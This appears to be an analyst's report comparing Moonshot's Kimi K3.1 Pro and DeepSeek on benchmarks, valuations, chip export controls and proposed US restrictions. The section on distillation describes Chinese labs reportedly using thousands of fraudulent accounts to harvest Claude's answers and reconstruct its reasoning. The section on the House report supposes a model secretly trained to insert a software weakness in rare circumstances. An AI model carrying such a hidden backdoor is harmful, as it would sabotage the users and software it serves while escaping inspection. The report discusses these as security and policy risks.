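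Private test questions are one possible reason, but most of K3.1 Pro's deficit to Opus 5.5 comes from public tests. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, and 60% of version 5 depends on private questions or hidden answers. 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, describes the change as a way to remove inflated scores. The next table shows K3.1 Pro's deficit to Opus 5.5 on four tests, multiplied by each test's weight in the index.

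| Test | Questions | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | 59% | 34% | 15% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond (expert knowledge and reasoning) | Public | 68% | 37% | 10% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Private | 46% | 25.5% | 15% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2 (research-level physics) | Private | 61% | 45% | 10% | 1.6 points |

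These four tests account for nearly all of the 12 points, and the two public ones for more than half. K3.1 Pro's lower score therefore seems to come mainly from weaknesses in science and expert knowledge, which the old index weighted less. This matters commercially because most of Moonshot's API customers probably want help with programming and office work, where K3.1 Pro is closer to the best models, while a drug company choosing a model for research would have good reason to choose a different one.

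### Coding tests

*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the largest improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro was on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the score rose from 13% to 67%, the highest of any model Artificial Analysis had tested. Moonshot's own test gave K3.1 Pro a similar score of 65.7%, but this was slightly below its figure of 66.4% for Opus 5.5.

Other coding tests show less progress. The score on Moonshot's internal test of long programming jobs rose only from about 56% to 61%, and the score on SciCode, which covers scientific programming, rose from 59% to 61%. The Terminal-Bench score may have risen more because Moonshot concentrated its training on similar work, or because the model became just capable enough to finish jobs it used to leave incomplete. The FrontierCode result supports the first, more cautious explanation. FrontierCode gives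 a code change zero if it fails any essential check, even if the program runs, and K3.1 Pro did no better on it than DeepSeek's much smaller model.

A model's coding score also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and runs its commands. DeepSeek tested V4.1-Flash on a set of programming tasks with eight harnesses, according to DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. The model scored 74.2% with the best harness and 65.6% with OpenAI's Codex. A gap of eight or nine points between the results two companies report for their own models can therefore come from the harness alone.

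The order has also changed quickly. In September, DeepSeek reported 31.2% for V4.1-Flash on Terminal-Bench 4.0, well above the 13% that Artificial Analysis measured for Moonshot's K3. On those figures, DeepSeek was ahead in early October, when Moonshot's last round had just closed, but three weeks later Moonshot was far ahead.

### Users' preferences

Arena, a company that publishes rankings based on people's use of AI models, covers something the tests above don't. In its web development ranking, users ask for a web page or app, compare what two models produce and choose the one they prefer. The ranking turns these votes into an Elo score, a system borrowed from chess in which the difference between two scores predicts how often one side wins:

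- expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their comparisons, but one that leads by 20 points wins only about 53%. Small differences near the top of such a ranking therefore indicate only a slight advantage.

K3 reached 1,679 points in July and became the first open-weight model to lead the web development ranking, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. By 20 October, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 was the top open-weight model in that ranking. It also led the open-weight models in Agent Arena, which tests models on longer jobs, and came 11th overall. DoNews' *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜首* (2026), a machine-written newsflash, says the result came from 7,498 real sessions. For a simple percentage, a sample that size would have a margin of error of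 about one percentage point, far smaller than in the coding tests.

Arena published this ranking three days before K3.1 Pro came out, so it compares DeepSeek's new model with Moonshot's old one. Praise for K3.1 Pro on social media is a poor substitute for a ranking, especially since Franzen reports unproven allegations on X about paid promotion of the model.

Artificial Analysis uses the same Elo method for GDPval-AA, in which AI judges compare models' work on tasks from 44 occupations. K3.1 Pro scored 1,846 and K3 scored 1,534, so the judges would be expected to prefer K3.1 Pro's work to K3's about 86% of the time. Opus 5.5 scored only 20 points higher than K3.1 Pro.

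### Valuation beside revenue and score

The next table lists each company's valuation as of 27 November, its latest reported ARR and the index scores from October. The two private companies' valuations come from their last funding rounds.

| Company | Valuation | Type of valuation | ARR | Revenue multiple on ARR | Index v5 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $90 billion | Post-money ($75 billion pre-money) | $1 billion, September | 90 | 32 |
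| Moonshot | $50 billion | Pre-money or post-money, unclear | $1 billion, August | 50 | 46 |
| Zhipu | $22 billion | Market capitalisation | $1.6 billion, August | 14 | 32 |
| MiniMax | $5 billion | Market capitalisation | $0.8 billion, August | 6 | 32 at most |

The order by valuation partly matches the order by score. Moonshot is above Zhipu and MiniMax on both, and MiniMax is last or joint last on both. DeepSeek is the exception, with the highest valuation but a score 14 points below Moonshot's. Its valuation is four times that of Zhipu, which has the same score and higher revenue. With only four companies, even a perfect match would be weak evidence of a link, since two unrelated rankings of four would match completely one time in 24.

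Valuations matched benchmark scores no better in July. Bloomberg reported that month that Moonshot was seeking a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, and Caijing reported that DeepSeek was seeking one of 500 billion yuan ($74 billion). Moonshot's K3 had just scored 57 on version 4.1 of the index. DeepSeek's V4-Pro had scored 44 on the same version in June, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). DeepSeek was seeking a valuation 48% higher than Moonshot's with a model that scored 13 points lower. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51, and the company was worth about $104 billion on 8 July. MiniMax's M3 tied with V4-Pro, but MiniMax was worth only $11–12 billion.

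Valuations came closest to matching benchmark results in June. Zhipu had both the best Chinese model and by far the highest valuation, and the models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot scored within a point of each other. But DeepSeek's first funding round valued it at more than twice as much as MiniMax, and more than twice as much as Moonshot in its latest completed round.

Zhipu's later history is evidence against the idea that a better model leads to a higher valuation. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The model scored 60 on a slightly revised version of the same index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*, three points above K3's July result. Zhipu's shares nevertheless lost more than two thirds of their value between the end of August and late November.

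New models move share prices in the short run. On the day investors reacted to K3, Zhipu's shares were down 21.9% and MiniMax's 13.8% by midday, according to a Reuters report summarised in AskFuzz's *chinas moonshot unveils worlds largest open ai model*. Investors can learn something about competition from such moves, but the next model can reverse them within weeks.

The valuations are more closely related to whether a company has listed than to its benchmark score. Both private companies are valued at 50 times ARR or more, and both listed companies at 14 times or less. Investors who had doubts in the autumn could push down only the listed companies' share prices, and Moonshot will face the same pressure once it lists.

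### Dollars per index point

Comparing Moonshot and DeepSeek by dividing each valuation by the index score gives a result that depends heavily on the day and the version of the index. The table uses $50 billion for Moonshot and $90 billion for DeepSeek throughout.

| Date and index version | Moonshot's score | DeepSeek's score | Moonshot, per point | DeepSeek, per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October, v4.3 | 44 (K3) | 45 | $1.14 billion | $2.00 billion |
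| 23 October, v4.3 | 55 (K3.1 Pro) | 45 | $0.91 billion | $2.00 billion |
| 27 October, v5 | 46 (K3.1 Pro) | 32 | $1.09 billion | $2.81 billion |

DeepSeek's valuation per benchmark point went from 1.8 times Moonshot's to 2.6 times in five days, although neither company's valuation nor DeepSeek's model had changed. If both valuations are pre-money, DeepSeek's becomes $75 billion and the 2.6 ratio falls to 2.2.

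The measure also assumes that every point is worth the same amount. A model that scores 20 may be almost impossible to sell when free ones score 30, while a few extra points at the top can win customers who need the best model. Moonshot would be worth $129 billion at DeepSeek's price per point and $32 billion at Zhipu's price per point on 27 November. That range is too wide to show whether $50 billion is reasonable.

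The valuation from Moonshot's last round is also hard to compare with K3.1 Pro's results, because the round had closed by 6 October, according to Bloomberg, more than two weeks before the model came out. Investors may have seen early results, but the only public scores they had were for K3. If K3.1 Pro makes Moonshot more valuable, the IPO price would be the first that could reflect it.

### What might explain DeepSeek's higher price

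DeepSeek's efficiency is the strongest technical argument for its valuation. In October, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 scored 45 on version 4.3 of the index and K3 scored 44, although V4.1-Flash-1017 has a fifth as many parameters as K3 and uses less than a sixth as many for each token. It also generated 230 tokens a second in Artificial Analysis' tests, three times as fast as K3.1 Pro.

DeepSeek's model generated 210 million tokens to complete the index, and K3.1 Pro generated 150 million. Multiplying tokens by active parameters gives a rough estimate that K3.1 Pro needed about 4.6 times as much computation as DeepSeek's model. But it cost customers eight times as much per task, so Moonshot charged about 1.7 times as much for each unit of computation. The estimate excludes input tokens and the cost of memory. Still, it suggests that DeepSeek passes most of its computing savings on to customers,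 and that its profit margin may be no higher than Moonshot's.

Investors might still value those savings because DeepSeek could later keep more of them by raising prices. If it doubled V4.1-Flash's price, a task would cost about $0.52, still a quarter of what it costs on K3.1 Pro. The August price rise was an early test, and Liang told investors that customers had stayed. Moonshot has less room to raise prices because several American models already cost about the same as its own.

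Usage also favours DeepSeek. The two companies reported the same ARR, but DeepSeek charges far less, so it must be doing several times as much work for its paying customers. According to two headlines from early August, shown alongside 吕's article, DeepSeek's models handled 8 trillion tokens in one day and were used three times as much as OpenAI's. The second figure probably covers a marketplace such as OpenRouter, since it is hard to believe for all use. Such counts also include tokens from other hosting firms, which don't have to pay DeepSeek under the MIT licence. High usage makes programmers more likely to build products around DeepSeek's models, but it is worth much less to investors than the same usage at Moonshot's prices.

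DeepSeek is also better known, largely because of the R1 model that drew users away from Kimi in early 2025. Its releases still get unusual attention, and Osawa wrote in *DeepSeek's Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* that October's minor update made "a big splash". Investors may also be paying for a model that doesn't exist yet. V4.1-Flash belongs to DeepSeek's cheaper line, and a V4.1-Pro with more than a trillion parameters could catch up with K3.1 Pro if the company can apply the same improvements to it. DeepSeek hasn't given a release date.

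State and corporate backing probably explains some of the difference, since strategic investors such as Tencent may accept a higher price, though no published figure shows how much of the difference it explains. The chip DeepSeek is designing could also make the company less dependent on Nvidia. But progress with Chinese chips can't by itself justify a valuation of $90 billion, because MiniMax's M4 already runs on them and MiniMax was worth only about $7 billion the day after M4 came out.

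The supply of DeepSeek shares may matter more than any of this. Most investors in its first round gave up voting rights to take part, so they were probably more worried about missing the investment than about paying too much. Moonshot has sold shares every few months, so investors who thought one round was too expensive could wait for the next.

### The lag behind closed models

Both companies also compete with American developers, which usually release better models first. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that in early December K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. EconoTimes gives 93 days, probably from the same calculation.

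An estimate of this kind is the number of days between K3.1 Pro and the first closed model to reach its level. EconoTimes mentions the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed to track models on one continuous scale. This avoids comparing scores from different versions of the Intelligence Index, on which K3 fell from 57 in July to 44 in October because the version changed, not because the model got worse. The lag is an average, however, and K3.1 Pro is level with the best closed models at command-line tasks but much further behind in science.

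Three months is a short delay for a customer who mainly wants a cheap model or one that runs on its own computers. The delay matters more to a company that could use OpenAI's models through an API instead. GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same as K3.1 Pro, $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and scored 55 on version 5 of the index, nine points higher.

Moonshot's safest customers are therefore those who can't or don't want to use American models. Businesses in mainland China are the largest such group, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there. But those businesses can choose DeepSeek, Zhipu or MiniMax instead. Moonshot took the best score among the four companies from Zhipu in July, lost it to Zhipu in August and regained it in October. If Moonshot lists in March 2027, K3.1 Pro will be about five months old, and none of those leads lasted that long.

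## American accusations, chip limits and proposed bans

Moonshot needs a steady supply of chips to keep releasing models, and it needs customers outside China to justify a $50 billion valuation. The US government can restrict its access to both. A Moonshot prospectus would have to describe American risks that differ widely in legal force.

| Risk | In force | Proposed | Alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
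| Distillation | Anthropic's terms of service | No known measure against Moonshot | Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers |
| Chips | Export ban on the best chips; licences for large-scale rental abroad | Bills on remote access, licence reviews and chip tracking | Moonshot obtained banned Nvidia servers |
| American customers | No general ban on Chinese open-weight models | A bar on federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | The models are a security risk |
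| Capital | Limits on private investment in Chinese AI; trade blacklist that includes Zhipu | Wider investment rules | None |

### The distillation accusations

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, and its terms of service forbid rivals from using distillation to copy Claude's abilities.

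On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of carrying out distillation attacks through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The table uses figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | Main evidence specific to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly four fifths | Timing matched its product plans; it switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours |
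| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | About a fifth | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Request data led to particular researchers; accounts shared payment methods |

Anthropic also relied on internet addresses and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It wrote that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts to collect examples of programming, data analysis and software tool use, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. If Moonshot had 500 accounts, each would have averaged 6,800 exchanges, which is hard to explain as staff trying out a competitor's product.

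This evidence is specific, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and supports chip export controls, and it argued that the campaigns make those controls more necessary.

Even if the account is accurate, it doesn't show how much Claude's answers improved Kimi. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected about 7 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the 15.5 trillion used to train the original K2. That is far too little to teach a model general knowledge, but it could matter late in training, when developers use much smaller sets of good examples to teach skills such as programming.

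None of the three companies seems to have published a detailed reply. Fortune asked how to distinguish illicit copying from standard industry practice, and the law gives no clear answer.

In July, the White House made a similar accusation about K3. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that AI researchers responded that the evidence was lacking, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

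Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, 38 days before K3 came out, so its answers could have entered only the last stages of K3's training. The researchers' point about innovation doesn't rule out such training, since a company can design a new kind of model and also train it on a competitor's answers.

Nobody seems to have sued or penalized Moonshot over distillation. Anthropic could sue for breach of its terms, but it would struggle to collect damages from a company in Beijing. Collecting could become easier if Moonshot signed revenue-sharing deals with American cloud companies, because a US court might order those companies to give Anthropic money they owed Moonshot. Two of the three companies Moonshot has approached, Amazon and Google, are large investors in Anthropic.

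The dispute could also raise Moonshot's costs. If Moonshot did use Claude's answers to train its models and Anthropic now blocks it, the company will have to pay experts to write more training examples or use more computing time to generate them with its own models.

### Buying and renting Nvidia chips

American export rules bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips, such as the GB300. They allow sales of the older H200 under licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it to China. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November, after a quarter in which the company sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data centre sales out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

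Beijing has also restricted the supply of American chips. It urges Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and has withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch*. Lifting the American restrictions would therefore not guarantee Moonshot a supply of chips.

Chinese companies have got around the export ban by renting chips abroad. Foreign data centres supply roughly 30% of their AI computing power, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected this rented supply to almost triple during 2027, to the equivalent of 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

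A US rule that took effect on 19 November makes that growth unlikely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets three main requirements:

- Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters in China.
- Data centres that already serve such companies on that scale must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.
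- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold for significant computing power at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, counted across all data centres that work together as one.

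A standard approximation shows what that limit means for a company like Moonshot:

- training computation = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

K3 has 104 billion active parameters. Training a model of that size on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ calculations. 760 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about two years to do this. But those chips have enough memory to hold more than 30 copies of K3, so Moonshot could still serve some customers using chips rented abroad without a licence.

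The rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use to recommend products or posts, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance can use the exemption for part of their work, but it is of little use to Moonshot.

### The shipment halt and its effect on Moonshot

Nvidia went further than the rule required. It told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report of 26 November summarised in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, told buyers about the halt. The report's three sources left open whether it would last only until the companies worked out how to comply.

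Lenders and data centre owners are also withdrawing. Bankers paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) mentions reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Moonshot could therefore lose rented capacity even if Washington granted licences freely.

An analyst at Maybank, a Malaysian bank, told Kok and colleagues that Moonshot and MiniMax were the most vulnerable Chinese developers, because they would have to rent computing capacity from rivals that built data centres early. Two of those rivals, Alibaba and Tencent, have a reason to help Moonshot because they own shares in it. But Tencent expects its own next generation of models to take longer, and Alibaba may scale back its data centre plans, so neither will have much capacity to spare.

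Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in July because it lacked computing power, so a tighter supply would limit its sales. It would also raise its costs. If scarcity raised rental prices by 20%, the assumed computing cost of the $7.50 programming job on K3 would rise from $4.50 to $5.40, and the gross margin would fall from 40% to 28%.

The White House has also accused Moonshot of getting chips illegally. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported in July that an official had accused the company of acquiring GB300 servers and using other GB300s in Thailand to build K3. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed. Bringing GB300s into China without a licence would break the export ban, but renting them in Thailand was widely thought to be legal at the time. The November rule includes statements that some earlier rentals were illegal, but Morrison Foerster calls those statements contestable.

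Large-scale smuggling does seem to have happened. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. They base this partly on trade figures, in which China records far more servers of Taiwanese origin than Taiwan records sending there. Those figures include ordinary servers and don't identify the buyers, so they aren't evidence against Moonshot in particular.

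### How far Chinese chips can fill the gap

Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Kok and colleagues. Without Nvidia's sales, the other suppliers would have to sell about 2.2 times as much as they did that year to keep the market the same size. They can't expand that fast. The chipmaker SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

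Chinese chips are better substitutes in running finished models than in training new ones. DeepSeek has published software for serving its models on Huawei's Ascend chips, and MiniMax designed M4 with Chinese chips in mind, according to Huxiu's *特朗普改口或撤回支持，黄仁勋15小时拷问妥协，东南亚算力中转站彻底落幕* (2026). Training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly for weeks, so slow connections or frequent faults do more damage than when each group of chips answers separate requests.

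Moonshot could move its customers' requests to Chinese chips and save its Nvidia chips for training. It would compete for the Chinese chips with much larger buyers, since Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance plan to shift part of their Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers, according to a Reuters report cited by Huxiu.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet policy, argues that the controls will push Chinese companies towards local chipmakers and so create the competitor Washington fears. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he points to China's $47 billion state fund for the chip industry, launched in 2024. His argument is plausible over several years, but new chip factories take too long to build to help Moonshot before a listing in early 2027.

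### What could change before the listing

The rule is already law, but the Bureau of Industry and Security is accepting comments until 19 January and could revise it. China has threatened countermeasures, and its trade truce with the United States expires on 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US* (2026). A new truce could make licences easier to get. But the November rule came out just as Trump was leaving for talks with Xi Jinping, which suggests that good relations don't guarantee leniency.

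Congress is more likely to tighten the controls than to loosen them. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed that Congress be able to review chip licences and that the Commerce Department track chips, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Analysts cited in ChinaTechNews' *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) expect the Democratic-led Congress that takes office in January to favour stricter limits. Nvidia has begun to support such legislation, according to Huxiu.

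Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Moonshot would take a large risk by relying on this gap, because the House bill could close it and the White House has already accused the company of misusing American technology.

### The proposal to restrict American users

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. It names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen found that companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough for the work. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American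 open models instead.

The chairmen consider the models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. The risk is greatest when a model writes software or controls other programs. Its developer could have trained it to insert a weakness in rare circumstances, and nobody can reliably find such behaviour by inspecting trillions of parameters. Anthropic adds that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to develop biological weapons.

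One argument against a ban is that a company running an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't have to send any data to China, and the developer can't change the model or switch it off. This addresses worries about spying better than worries about hidden behaviour. A ban would also raise costs for American companies and reduce competition for the makers of closed models.

The warning about removal applies only to some uses. A company that uses a model through an API can often switch to another within days. Anysphere, which built its own model on top of Kimi K2.5, would have to repeat much of that work on a different base model.

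A ban limited to federal contracts would probably cost Moonshot little directly. It is unlikely to sell much to American government contractors, and companies that run K3 for their own staff pay Moonshot nothing. The indirect cost could be much larger. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all have large federal contracts, so a broadly worded ban could discourage them from offering K3 to anyone. Some contractors would also stop using K3 altogether so they wouldn't have to prove which projects had used it.

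Moonshot has not published its American revenue, so outsiders cannot tell how much it could lose there. At 50 times ARR, each $100 million of lost ARR would cut the valuation by $5 billion, and investors might also lower the multiple if they expected slower growth abroad.

These are only recommendations, and private companies can still use Kimi. The two chairmen will probably lose their posts when the Democrats take control in January, but a ban on federal use could attract support from both parties, as chip controls have.

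### Whether American funds could buy the shares

The US Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese AI developers since January 2025. Its outbound investment rule bars Americans from investing in a private Chinese company that develops a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must report investments in developers of models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ calculations.

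By the approximation above, training the original K2, with 32 billion active parameters, took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which put it in the reporting range. K3 would pass the higher limit if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than it used for K2. American private investors are therefore very probably barred from investing in Moonshot, and the investors who set the $50 billion price came from a smaller pool than an IPO could reach.

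The rule makes an exception for shares that trade on an exchange, including one outside the United States, as long as the buyer gets no special rights. American funds could therefore buy Moonshot's shares after trading begins in Hong Kong. It is less certain that they could buy in the IPO itself, because investors commit their money before the shares trade. Cornerstone investors commit earliest, so an American fund would probably want the Treasury's guidance before becoming one.

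Moonshot's banks could also exclude Americans to avoid some American legal risk, using an exemption called Regulation S for companies that sell shares only outside the United States. The battery maker CATL used the exemption when it listed in Hong Kong in 2025, which shut out investors based in the United States, although American funds with offshore accounts could take part.

In December 2025 Congress wrote an expanded version of the programme into law and gave the Treasury 450 days, until mid-March 2027, to issue new regulations. Moonshot may be listing at that time. The law keeps an exception for publicly traded securities, so the expansion should affect private funding rounds more than the IPO.

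The trade blacklist, officially the Entity List, restricts supplies rather than investment. American companies need a licence to send a listed company any goods, software or technology that the export rules cover, and the Commerce Department usually refuses. The department added Zhipu in January 2025, but Zhipu still raised $641 million in its IPO a year later and $4 billion in July.

A separate Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial companies does stop Americans from buying those companies' shares, even on an exchange. Americans who already hold shares normally have a year to sell. Moonshot doesn't appear to be on either list. If the Treasury added it to this one, American funds could not buy its shares, and other investors might demand a lower price because they would have fewer people to sell to.

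Being added to the Entity List could still hurt Moonshot's business. It would end any chance of buying H200s and could complicate technical cooperation with American cloud companies. The Commerce Department can act quickly, as it did on 23 November, when it moved to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

Another rule would extend the blacklist to companies at least half owned by companies already on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) delays the rule until 10 January 2027, the day the trade truce expires. Moonshot is unlikely to have such an owner, but the rule could cover some of the Chinese companies it rents computing power from.
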